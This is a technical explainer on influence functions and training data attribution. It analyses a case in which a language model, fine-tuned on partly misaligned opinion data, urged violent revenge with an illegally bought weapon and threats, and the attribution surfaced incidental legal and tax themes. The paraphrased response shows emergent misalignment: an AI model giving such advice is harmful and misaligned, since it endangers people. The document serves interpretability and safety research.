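# Influence functions and distractor tokens: why tracing a model's behaviour to its training data can return the query's topic instead

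## What an influence function measures

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a trained model does. If a language model tells a user with diabetes to skip insulin doses, an investigator may want to know which of the thousands or billions of texts it learned from made that response likely. One of the most widely studied tools for this is the influence function, a formula that estimates how some number computed from the model would change if one training example had counted slightly more during training. The idea comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into deep learning.

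A known weakness of the method is that the highest-ranked examples can share a response's topic or wording but have little to do with the behaviour under investigation. In one case from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), the method traced a violent answer about revenge to training text about legal terms and tax relief. To see how this can happen, we need to know what the formula computes.

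A separate family of methods, input attribution, identifies the words in the prompt that mattered, usually as a heatmap over those words. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) contrasts such heatmaps with tracing a prediction back to training examples. Input attribution takes the finished model as given, whereas Koh and Liang wanted to explain where the model came from. This report covers only training data attribution, which always ranks training examples. The two are easy to confuse because incidental words in a response affect that ranking.

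### From retraining to a formula

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, written $\theta$. The loss on a text $z$, $L(z,\theta)$, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that text, so a higher probability means a lower loss. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient to lower the average loss. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually much shorter and on a smaller dataset, often to give the model a particular manner or skill.

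The query is the prompt and response that the investigator wants to trace to training data. The measured quantity, $f(\theta)$, is the number whose change the investigator wants to attribute to training examples. For now, $f(\theta)$ is the log-probability of the query's response given its prompt, which is the negative of the loss on that response.

The direct way to find a training example's contribution is to remove it, retrain the model, and see how the measured quantity changes. Doing this for all $n$ training examples takes $n$ retrainings, which is infeasible for a large language model. An influence function estimates the result using only the trained model, in three steps.

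**Upweight one example.** Training looks for the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss $J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, and the minimum shifts to

$$\theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon=0$ recovers the original model. Setting $\epsilon=1/n$ amounts to adding a second copy of the example, and $\epsilon=-1/n$ removes it.

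**Differentiate the optimality condition.** At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon))+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta^*(\epsilon))=0.$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, which means its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. Taking that derivative at $\epsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\theta^*)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

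Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The result describes how all the weights would start to change if the example counted for more.

**Apply the chain rule.** The measured quantity depends on the weights, so its rate of change is its own gradient multiplied by the movement of the weights, $-\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Because $f$ is the negative of the query loss $L(q)$, the two minus signs cancel:

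$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

From here on, a positive score means that the training example made the response more likely. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) use the same convention. Koh and Liang instead define the score as the change in the query's loss when the example gains weight, so an example that supports the response gets a negative score. The derivation by Kowal and colleagues does the same. Checking the convention before comparing published rankings or running someone else's code avoids a flipped sign, which would put the examples that most oppose the behaviour at the top of the list.

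The scores also estimate the size of each example's effect. Removing an example changes the response's log-probability by roughly $-I/n$. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, a score of 50 therefore predicts a drop of 0.005, or about half a percent of the response's probability, so even the top-ranked example can have very little effect by itself.

### The Hessian and what replaces it

Without $H^{-1}$, the formula would be a dot product of two gradients, which is large whenever the query and the training example push the same weights in the same direction. The Hessian measures how sharply the average training loss curves when the weights move in a given direction. Where the loss curves sharply, the other examples keep the weights from moving far when one example is upweighted slightly. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$,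 the curvature correction, shrinks a gradient's components along sharply curved directions and enlarges those along flatter ones.

A made-up model with two weights shows how curvature can change the ranking. Let the query's gradient be $(3,1)$, and let training examples A and B have gradients $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The plain dot products are 6 for A and 2 for B, so A ranks first. Now suppose the training loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second. Dividing each weight's contribution by its curvature lowers A's score to 0.6 and leaves B's at 2, so B ranks first.

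Koh and Liang saw this in a simple classifier (logistic regression) that told handwritten 1s from 7s. When they dropped the Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image counted as helpful, and every image with the other label as harmful. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. When they restored the Hessian, many images with the same label as the test image turned out to be harmful.

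The Hessian is hard to store and invert because it has one row and one column for every weight. A model with 100 million weights, small by current standards, has a Hessian with $10^{16}$ entries, which take up about 40 petabytes at four bytes each. The computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Koh and Liang avoided constructing the matrix by using iterative methods to approximate the product of $H^{-1}$ and the query's gradient. They then took the dot product of that vector with each training gradient. This helps a great deal, but for a large network the iteration can need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

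Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters (the largest earlier application they knew of had 300 million) by using eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). EK-FAC builds on K-FAC, a simpler approximation that ignores interactions between layers, so each layer gets its own block of the curvature matrix. Within a layer, K-FAC assumes that the incoming signals are statistically independent of the gradients at the layer's output, which lets two small matrices approximate the block. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block would have about 256 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 32 million in total. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and makes another pass over the data to measure the curvature along each one more accurately.

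That extra pass may make little difference. On a GPT-2-type model, Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 when both methods were applied in the same way. The comparison covered only 16 query pairs per grammatical phenomenon, so the result is only suggestive, but they judged the correction not worth the extra computation and used plain K-FAC in their main experiments. Other shortcuts are harder to see in a finished ranking. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights, and treated the attention layers as fixed. Kowal and colleagues mostly used the self-attention layers instead, because these needed much less memory and gave similar results.

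Gradient similarity, the option that needs the least computation, replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves every direction unchanged. The score is then the dot product of the two gradients, or their cosine if the user first scales them to equal length so that a few very large gradients don't dominate. This method needs no fitting, and it does more than match words because it uses the trained model's gradients. But it ignores how much a parameter change in each direction would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. *Steering by Influence* (2026) argues that the curvature correction favours influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the model broadly, and uses the uncorrected score for comparison. In tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of three methods at finding training sentences with a known property.

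### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumed that training had reached a unique minimum and that the loss curved upwards in every direction around it. Neural networks usually violate all of these assumptions. Many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and engineers stop training before the loss has settled. The Hessian can then have flat directions, which make it impossible to invert, or directions that curve downwards.

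The standard fix is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ and add damping. The Gauss–Newton matrix treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights near their current values and, for the usual language-model loss, never has negative curvature. Damping adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction to avoid division by zero, so $H^{-1}$ in the formula becomes $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$. The choice of $\lambda$ matters because a value much larger than the curvatures nearly removes the correction, and the ranking approaches that of gradient similarity.

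These repairs change what the score estimates. For logistic regression, Koh and Liang removed single examples, retrained, and found that the actual changes closely matched the predicted ones. Later work on neural networks found much worse agreement, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that the original form performs poorly in practice. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the mismatch into five parts and attributes most of it to three: starting the imagined retraining at the finished weights instead of from scratch, adding a damping term that pulls towards those weights, and stopping the original training before it converged. The errors from approximating a curve by a straight line and from solving the equations inexactly were at least ten times smaller for most of the networks tested.

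Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions fairly accurately approximate what they call the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how a measured quantity would change if the finished model were trained a little more on one example, with penalties for changing its predictions on the training data and for moving its weights. That may be enough for finding mislabelled or unusually influential examples, but it falls short of showing what would have happened if the example had never been in the training data. Grosse and colleagues checked their own estimates against this function, but concede that they did not test how well it captures the training phenomena they care about. They expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations inside a network during training.

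Full retraining is also an imperfect standard for comparison. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work showing that the effect of removing one example varies with the randomness of the training run, and that removing examples one at a time can miss the combined effect of a group.

### The user chooses the measured quantity

The algebra works for any number $f$ that varies smoothly with the weights, such as a log-probability or the summed loss over several responses. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a plain-language companion to the paper by Grosse and colleagues, begins from "some measure of interest" and gives the probability of a response as an example. The choice of $f$ matters because the query enters the formula only through $\nabla f$. Two investigators with the same model, training data and Hessian can therefore get different rankings if they choose different measures.

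By far the most common choice of quantity to measure is the loss on one whole response. The model already computes it, and for a short factual answer it may be close to what the investigator had in mind. It is less suited to a behaviour such as malice or flattery, because it reflects the probability of one particular string of words, including words unrelated to the behaviour, and the formula doesn't separate those from the words the investigator cares about. Kowal and colleagues make this objection and propose measuring an internal signal for the trait instead, a method they call Concept Influence.

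The work on this problem relies on three further ideas.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on narrow, flawed data. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, when models fine-tuned on material such as insecure code also behaved badly in areas the data didn't cover. It is a hard test for attribution because the training examples responsible may look nothing like the response they helped to produce.

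A concept direction is a vector that represents a trait or topic in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Its dot product with a layer's activations is a number that should be high when the trait or topic is present and low when it is absent. Researchers have found such directions for traits including "evil" and sycophancy.

A sparse autoencoder feature also corresponds to a direction in the activations, but nobody picks the concept in advance. The sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large set, and each direction usually gets a short text label afterwards. Kowal and colleagues used these features to group training examples, so that they could see which themes most influenced a response without judging the top examples by eye.

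## A question about revenge that returned legal and tax text

The case comes from an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model with about 7 billion weights, on answers to politically sensitive survey questions. Half of the answers were benign, with the assistant saying it had no personal opinions and setting out several views. The other half were misaligned, with strong biases, invented statistics and conspiracy theories. One question was whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. The benign answer was that this is subjective, while the misaligned answer described leaked documents about a secret German plan for dominance. They trained the model for one pass over the mixed data using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

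They then asked the fine-tuned model how it would get revenge on someone who had hurt it deeply. The response encouraged a violent attack with an illegally bought weapon, included made-up statistics, and ended with advice to threaten the target. It also included, as odd asides, the claims that the weapon's sellers "only require identity verification like any other online service" and that the threat "requires no privacy concerns under freedom of speech laws".

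The asides and the clauses around them make up 27 of the response's 91 words, and all 27 count towards the loss on the response.

### From example scores to groups

Kowal and colleagues first used EK-FAC to score every training example's influence on the revenge response. By default, they estimated the curvature from 5,000 training examples, with damping of 0.001. They also scored each example with Concept Influence, which uses the model's activation along an "evil" direction instead of the loss.

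They then grouped the examples by sparse autoencoder feature, because people who look for themes by eye can disagree, miss patterns, or find the patterns they expect. The grouping worked as follows:

1. They ran the training examples through a second language model, Google's Gemma, and took the activations at its layer 20.
2. The sparse autoencoder turned those activations into a value for each of its features. A feature counted as active if its value passed a threshold of 0.1.
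3. For each feature, they added up the influence scores of the training examples on which it was active.
4. They split each total into the part from misaligned examples and the part from benign ones.

Each group takes its name from the feature's label, so "tax relief" in the resulting figure means that the training examples that activated a feature with that label had a high total influence score. It does not mean that the words "tax relief" were found in the query, and the figure is not a heatmap of the response. One training example can count towards many groups, because a text usually activates many features.

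The paper gives the second model as "Gemma-3-9B Instruct", which is almost certainly a mistake for Gemma-2-9B-IT, the instruction-tuned 9-billion-weight model of the previous generation. Kowal and colleagues label Concept Influence's top group "assertions related to historical contexts of slavery and race relations". Neuronpedia, a website for browsing sparse autoencoder features, lists a feature with exactly that label at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The feature comes from Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind (2024) trained on the 2-billion and 9-billion versions of Gemma 2. Sparse autoencoders for Gemma 3 came in a separate release, Gemma Scope 2. The mistake doesn't affect the influence scores, but readers need the right model to look up the features.

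### What the two methods returned

Kowal and colleagues name "legal terms", "tax relief" and "culinary experiences" among the top groups for the ordinary influence function. For Concept Influence, they name historical oppression and slavery, conspiracy theories, apocalyptic themes, criminality and societal critique. The table compares each group's label with the wording of the prompt and response.

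| Method | Group | Related wording in the prompt or response |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Legal terms | Yes: speech laws, privacy, identity verification |
| Influence function | Tax relief | Nothing about tax |
| Influence function | Culinary experiences | None |
| Concept Influence | Historical oppression and slavery | None |
| Concept Influence | Conspiracy theories | None |
| Concept Influence | Apocalyptic themes | None |
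| Concept Influence | Criminality | Yes: an illegal purchase, an attack and a threat |
| Concept Influence | Societal critique | None |

Kowal and colleagues regard the Concept Influence groups as semantically relevant to the behaviour. That is easy to accept for criminality, but it's harder to see why slavery or the apocalypse should be closer to a question about personal revenge than the law is. These themes do resemble the misaligned half of the training data, which contains conspiracy theories and hostile claims about whole groups of people.

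That resemblance may be what an investigator wants. If the misaligned answers made the model malicious in general, a method that traces a malicious response to those answers has found the right data, even though the answers don't mention revenge. Kowal and colleagues report that misaligned examples accounted for almost all the activity in the top Concept Influence groups. This is better evidence than the labels, because the researchers knew which half of the dataset each example came from.

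But the split within a group also depends on the feature. A conspiracy-theory feature is active mostly on misaligned answers whichever method computes the scores, since benign answers rarely contain conspiracy theories. The evidence for Concept Influence is that it ranked such groups at the top.

The two methods also agreed more than the figure suggests. Their scores for individual training examples correlated at 0.37 to 0.45 on every dataset except the medical advice one. The figure shows only the top few groups, where the difference is easiest to see.

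### Do the incidental words explain the result?

In the figure's caption, Kowal and colleagues describe legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences as concepts "mentioned in the query" but unrelated to the trait of interest. In a summary on the website of FAR.AI, the research organisation where most of them work, they attribute the legal and tax clusters to "distractor" tokens, writing that the clusters came up "simply because they appeared in the text". A distractor token here is a token in the query that is incidental to the behaviour under study but still contributes to the query's gradient.

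This explanation fits the legal group. The response mentions laws, privacy and identity checks, so training examples with similar language could well have made those words more probable. If they did, the influence function correctly identified examples that affected the response's wording, although the investigator wanted to find the examples behind the model's behaviour.

Going by the caption's labels alone, distractor tokens can account for at most one of the three groups, because neither the prompt nor the response contains a word about tax or food.

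The tax group may be less strange than its label suggests. Neuronpedia lists a feature for the same layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT with the label "terms related to tax relief and exemptions". It also shows labels for this feature from two other language models, and both describe exemption from penalties, liability or obligations without mentioning tax. The words the feature most strongly promotes in Gemma's output include "exemption", "exempted" and "excused".

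If this is the feature in the figure, the group may consist of training examples about exemptions from rules. The second aside in the response contains a similar claim, that the threat is supposedly free of privacy concerns because of speech laws. Distractor tokens could then explain two of the three groups. This match is weaker than the one for the slavery feature, because it rests only on the similar wording of the labels.

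The food group remains unexplained. Parts of the response read like advertising, with a customisable product and an invented statistic about how many users choose an option, and text about restaurants or cooking might share that style. This is a guess that can't be checked from the figure.

### Other reasons for the odd groups

An influence score for a large model can be noisy because it depends on several approximations. Kowal and colleagues tested one of these, using only some of the model's layers. When they used every fifth or sixth layer, the scores for the medical and maths datasets had a correlation of only 0.6 to 0.7 with the scores from all layers. In almost all other settings the correlation stayed above 0.9, which is reassuring for the opinions dataset, and their main results used every self-attention layer anyway. But the test did not measure errors from the curvature estimate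 or from damping. They also cite a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues, which found that large influence scores can accompany negligible changes in a model's behaviour.

When scores are added up over a large group, their errors partly cancel if they are independent. But the real effects can cancel too, because some examples have positive scores and others negative ones, and the total may then be so small that the errors matter a lot. With thousands of features to rank, a few irrelevant ones could reach the top by chance.

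The bars in the figure show total influence, so a feature that is active on many examples can rank high even if each example has little influence. Suppose one feature is active on 1,000 training examples with an average score of 0.01, and another is active on 20 examples with an average score of 0.4. The first feature ranks higher, with a total of 10 against 8, although its average example has one-fortieth of the influence. Legal language is probably common in answers about politics, so the legal feature may be active on a large group of examples regardless of the query.

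A group's size also depends on how active a feature must be for a text to join it. In the sample of general text that Neuronpedia uses, the slavery feature is active on 0.947% of tokens and the exemption feature on 0.388%. In a text of 200 tokens, that is about 1.9 and 0.8 tokens on average. Kowal and colleagues give a threshold of 0.1 but don't say whether a single token above it is enough. If it is, one word can put a training example in the "tax relief" group.

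Neuronpedia's labels can be poor. Language models write them by trying to summarise what activates a feature, and the results can disagree badly. The slavery feature has four labels. One model wrote the label that Kowal and colleagues quote, and another wrote "race and culture contrasts". A third wrote "Follows a period", which would make it a feature about punctuation. GPT-5's label describes "strongly opinionated, value-laden assertions" that make emphatic judgements about what is true or ought to be.

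The interpretation of the main result depends on which label is right. If GPT-5's label is right, Concept Influence's top group consists of emphatic opinions and has no particular connection to slavery. "Emphatic opinions" nearly describes the whole misaligned half of this dataset, because the assistant declines to give opinions in the benign half. Concept Influence would still have succeeded in finding the misaligned data, but it would be a mistake to conclude that text about the history of slavery taught the model to recommend violence.

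The same problem affects the influence function's groups. "Culinary experiences" sounds irrelevant, but the label alone doesn't show what the training examples in that group contained. Reading 20 of them would probably be more informative.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen but grouped the training data with features from Gemma. The groups therefore reflect distinctions that Gemma makes between texts, which may differ from the distinctions that mattered when Qwen learned from them. A pattern that affected Qwen's weights might be spread over many Gemma features, or might not match any well-labelled one. Kowal and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as an efficient and simple way to cluster the data, but do not claim they are the best way. They mention text embeddings as one alternative.

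Neither poor labels nor borrowed features alone can explain the difference between the two lists, because both methods used the same groups. Either problem can still make a list look stranger, or more sensible, than the training examples behind it.

### The 2,000-fold ratio

Kowal and colleagues also report that Concept Influence's top group had an influence score nearly 2,000 times higher than the influence function's top group. The two scores are in different units, so this ratio doesn't show how much better Concept Influence works. The ordinary influence function's score is a change in the loss on the response for a given extra weight on the training examples, while Concept Influence's score is a change in an activation along the evil direction.

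The size of an activation along a direction depends on the length of the vector that represents the direction. A vector ten times as long points the same way and gives the same ranking, but it makes every Concept Influence score ten times larger and raises the ratio from 2,000 to 20,000. Similarly, the loss can be a sum or an average over the response's tokens, and for a response of 100 tokens these differ by a factor of 100. Switching from one to the other would change the ratio to 20 or 200,000, depending on which was used first, without changing either ranking.

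A fairer comparison would measure how far each method's top group stands out from that method's other groups. Suppose, for illustration, that the influence function's top group scores 0.5 and its group scores typically vary by 0.1, while Concept Influence's top group scores 1,000 and its group scores typically vary by 400. The ratio of the top scores is 2,000, but the influence function's top score is five times its typical variation and Concept Influence's is only two and a half times. In this example, the influence function picks out its top group more clearly despite its much smaller score. Kowal and colleagues' ratio can't show which method's top group stands out more in the real data.

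### What one query can establish

The revenge query shows that the most prominent themes in an influence function's ranking can have labels with no obvious connection to the malice in a response. An investigator who expected the labels to identify the misaligned data would have been misled.

The figure can't show how often distractor tokens skew the results. It covers one response from one model, fine-tuned on one synthetic dataset, and researchers tend to choose illustrations that make their point clearly. The legal asides are also unusually prominent in this response, and a malicious answer that stuck to its subject might have led to a different list of training examples.

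The figure doesn't establish the cause either. Showing that the asides produced the legal group would require removing them from the response, recomputing the scores and checking whether the group dropped in the ranking. Kowal and colleagues report no such test, so the legal group might rank where it does because of the asides, the amount of legal language in the dataset, or both.

A ranking that produces an odd list of themes can still be useful. In the same paper's retraining experiments, removing the examples that the ordinary influence function ranked highest made the model less malicious, although Concept Influence did better. Both methods may work less well on other data. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee filtered fine-tuning data for OLMo, an open language model, and no attribution method they tried beat random filtering on most behaviours.

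## Why incidental words can dominate the score

The revenge case does not establish whether the legal asides produced the legal group, but it is easier to show that they could have. The influence formula has no term that singles out the behaviour, and under fairly ordinary conditions a handful of incidental words can outweigh the words that carry it.

### Every token counts

A language model produces a response one token at a time. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, and taking the negative logarithm turns that product into a sum. For a prompt $x$ and response tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$,

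$$L(q,\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t,\qquad \ell_t=-\log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the influence score splits in the same way:

$$I(z,q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla \ell_t^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

Each token of the response adds one equally weighted term to the loss. Some implementations divide the loss by the number of tokens, but for a single query this divides every training example's score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

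A behaviour token is a token that carries the behaviour under study. Someone reading the revenge response can pick out the behaviour tokens immediately, but the formula has no input for that judgement.

Tokens with equal weights can still contribute unequally to the score, because each token's term depends on the size of its gradient and on how closely that gradient aligns with the training example's. Both can be greater for incidental words.

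### Improbable tokens have larger gradients

The model's last step is to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary and convert the scores into probabilities. Let $p$ be the vector of probabilities at one position, and $e_y$ a vector with a one at the token that actually comes next and zeros everywhere else. The gradient of that token's loss with respect to the scores is $p-e_y$. Its entry for the actual token is that token's probability minus one, and its entry for any other token is that token's probability. The gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is this vector multiplied by the layer's input. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) and *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) both use $p-e_y$ to write out this gradient, with the sign reversed because they differentiate the log-probability rather than the loss.

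Suppose the actual token has a probability of 0.95. Its entry in the gradient vector is −0.05, and the other entries add up to 0.05. The vector is longest when one other token has all the remaining probability, which gives a length of $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.05^2}\approx 0.07$. If the actual token has a probability of 0.05 instead, its entry is −0.95, so the vector's length is at least 0.95 however the rest is spread. The improbable token's gradient is therefore at least 13 times as long as the probable one's.

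| Probability of the actual token | Shortest possible gradient | Longest possible gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.34 |

These lengths are for the output scores. Backpropagation multiplies the vector by a series of matrices to get the gradients of earlier layers, and those matrices can stretch some directions more than others. The factor of 13 therefore doesn't hold exactly for earlier layers, but a token with a tiny error at the output will usually have a small gradient throughout the network.

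Kowal and colleagues took their queries from the fine-tuned model's own responses, choosing those that a language-model judge rated highest for the trait. If fine-tuning has made malicious words probable, those words now have weak gradients.

Suppose that at some point in a response the model gives "attack" a probability of 0.9 and "forgive" 0.1. If it writes "attack", the gradient of the loss with respect to their logits is $(-0.1, 0.1)$. If it writes "forgive", the gradient is $(0.9, -0.9)$. Weighting each gradient by the probability of its token gives $0.9\times(-0.1)+0.1\times 0.9=0$ for the first entry, and the second is also zero. For any probabilities, the gradient at the output is exactly zero when averaged over the tokens the model would produce. The gradient of one sampled response therefore comes entirely from the ways that response was unusual for the model. If malice is normal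 for the fine-tuned model and remarks about speech laws are a fluke, the gradient may reflect speech laws more than malice.

The model may also start behaving maliciously early in the response. Once it has recommended an attack, the next words about carrying it out are fairly predictable, so perhaps only the first few behaviour tokens have large gradients. An aside changes the subject, so at least its opening words are hard to predict.

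Kowal and colleagues don't report token-by-token gradients for the revenge response, so all of this is inferred from the arithmetic and could be wrong. They chose the responses rated most malicious, so their queries should be more malicious than the model's average response, and an unusually malicious word would be improbable and have a strong gradient. Some large gradients probably come from tokens that are neither legal nor malicious. For instance, the response contains an invented percentage, and an exact number is hard to predict even when some number is bound to come next. Running the response once through the fine-tuned model would show how probable each token was.

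### How a training text matches the query

The direction of a token's gradient, not its size, determines which training examples the token favours. We can work out this direction exactly for most of a transformer's weights.

These weights sit in linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a matrix of weights. At position $t$ in the query, let $a_t$ be the layer's input (its activation) and let $\delta_t$ be the error signal, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that position. The gradient for the weight matrix is then $\sum_t \delta_t a_t^{\top}$, as Grosse and colleagues write it for the multilayer perceptron layers. A training example has a gradient of the same form. If we mark its quantities with a prime and its positions with $s$, the dot product of the two gradients is

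$$\sum_t\sum_s\,(a_t\cdot a'_s)\,(\delta_t\cdot\delta'_s).$$

*AlphaToken* (2026), which estimates the value of individual response tokens in post-training, uses the same identity for a single pair of tokens. The sum pairs every position in the query with every position in the training text. A pair contributes a lot only when its activation similarity and error-signal similarity are both large. Activation similarity is high when the layer receives similar inputs at the two positions, which usually means similar words in similar contexts. Error-signal similarity is high when the same change in the layer's output would make both next tokens more probable.

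In the last layer this strongly favours identical words. For example, two positions might have identical inputs, with the model dividing its probability evenly among 20 possible next tokens. The error-signal similarity is then 0.95 if the query and the training text continue with the same token, and −0.05 if they continue with different tokens from the 20. Even a perfect synonym slightly lowers the training text's score, because the two words compete for the same probability. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* proves this for any number of equally likely tokens. It studies training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, where the effect is a problem for a different reason.

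The preference for shared words is weaker below the last layer. The error signal reaches those layers through the last layer's weights, which hold one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Words with similar vectors produce similar error signals, so texts can match by meaning as well as by shared words. For example, a training text about an assault can match a query about an attack. But the query's asides can also match by meaning, so a training text about privacy law matches a remark about privacy law in the earlier layers as well as the last.

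A training text's length also affects its score. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) writes the double sum for two samples with $K$ and $K'$ tokens as $KK'$ times the sum of two terms, a product of average similarities and a remainder. With the same average similarity, a training text of 400 tokens thus scores four times as high as one of 100. The remainder disappears if error signals and activations don't vary together within a text. In language they clearly do, since the error depends on which word comes next, so averaging each text into a single vector would lose the word-level matches.

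The curvature correction changes the two similarities, but the score is still a sum over pairs. Under K-FAC without damping, each pair contributes $(a_t^{\top}A^{-1}a'_s)(\delta_t^{\top}S^{-1}\delta'_s)$, where $A$ and $S$ are two small matrices that together approximate the layer's curvature. They capture which activations and errors are common in the training data, and inverting them discounts the common ones. The effect somewhat resembles BM25, a keyword search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The correction should therefore reduce the weight of full stops and words like "the", but it may increase the weight of a legal term that seldom occurs in the training data.

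### When the score is a sum over shared words

A language model begins by looking up a stored vector, called an embedding, for each input token. This lookup is a linear layer whose input has a one for that token and zeros elsewhere, so the activation similarity is 1 when two tokens are the same and 0 when they differ. In this layer, the double sum therefore includes only words that both texts contain.

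In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), Yeh, Taly and colleagues turned this into an attribution method by applying TracIn to the embeddings alone. TracIn is a form of gradient similarity that adds up dot products from several checkpoints saved during training.

The score is less crude than a count of shared words, because the error signals still depend on context. Yeh and colleagues compared sentence pairs that all contained the word "not" once, using a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The word contributed 0.34 when two pairs used it in the same way and had the same label, −0.12 when the negation was similar but the labels were opposite, and −0.05 when one pair used an ordinary negation and the other used "not only". A single word can still account for most of a score. One training comment shared several words with two test comments,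 but "lazy" contributed −7.6 of the total of −9.2 for the first, and "end" contributed −3.12 of −3.45 for the second. These scores were negative because the labels differed.

Yeh and colleagues then tested the rankings by removing top-ranked examples and retraining. For a toxic-comment classifier, they removed between 10 and 100 of the 50,000 training examples, retrained ten times at each step, and measured the average change in the model's prediction for the correct class on 40 test comments. They did the same for a news-topic classifier, with 100 test articles.

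| Ranking method | Drop, toxic comments | Drop, news topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity on the embeddings | 0.100 | 0.166 |
| Word overlap multiplied by similarity of output errors | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| Gradient similarity on the last layer | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| Influence function on the last layer | 0.008 | 0.018 |

A score built mostly on word overlap beat an influence function, which suggests that overlap is more than an artefact. The comparison somewhat favours the overlap score, because the influence function used only the last layer, where Yeh and colleagues found that scores for different examples tend to be large and to cancel each other out. Overlap also didn't help on the sentence-pair task, where one negation can reverse the answer. Removing the examples that the overlap score ranked highest changed the prediction by 0.004 on that task, compared with 0.198 for the embedding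 method.

In a further experiment, Yeh and colleagues removed examples only from the 5,000 training comments that shared the fewest words with each test comment. When they trained the model in the ordinary way, these removals changed nothing, whichever method chose the examples. The removals had a measurable effect only when they froze the embeddings during training. In this small classifier, then, training examples that shared few words with the test comment had very little influence on the model's prediction for it.

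Influence scores depend less on shared words in larger language models. Grosse and colleagues traced a response in which an AI assistant asked to "continue existing". For a model with 810 million parameters, all of the top 20 training passages shared short strings of tokens with the query and had little or no other connection to it. One was about an Israeli governing coalition that had no right to "continue existing". For their model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared few tokens with the query, and the top one was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer faces being left behind. They also found that the lowest and highest layers are tied most closely to the tokens, while the middle layers represent more abstract patterns, as the derivation would suggest.

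Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, measured influence between individual tokens by perturbing a trained model's weights many times and recording which token losses rose and fell together. In Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the strongest links included "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three", so the model does connect words by meaning. But when they added up the links over a whole response about an assistant's goals, the top passages had many overlapping tokens. Full stops matched full stops, and "service" matched "services" and "serving". This illustrates how a sum over all token pairs can hide the meaningful ones, although they searched only 400 passages, which may not have included better matches.

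The model in the revenge case has 7 billion parameters, which is between these sizes, so matches on both words and themes would be unsurprising.

### Prompt words count too

The loss covers only the response, so one might expect the wording of the prompt not to matter. It enters by two routes.

A transformer's attention layers copy information forward from earlier positions, so the activations at each response token contain information about the prompt. Two identically worded responses will have different activations if one follows a question about revenge and the other a question about tax. Training examples whose prompts resemble the query's prompt therefore have activations more similar to the query's.

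Prompt positions also have their own gradients. What the model computes at a prompt token affects the loss on the response tokens that attend to it, so the error signal at that prompt token is not zero. In the last layer, however, only the final prompt position contributes, because it predicts the first token of the response.

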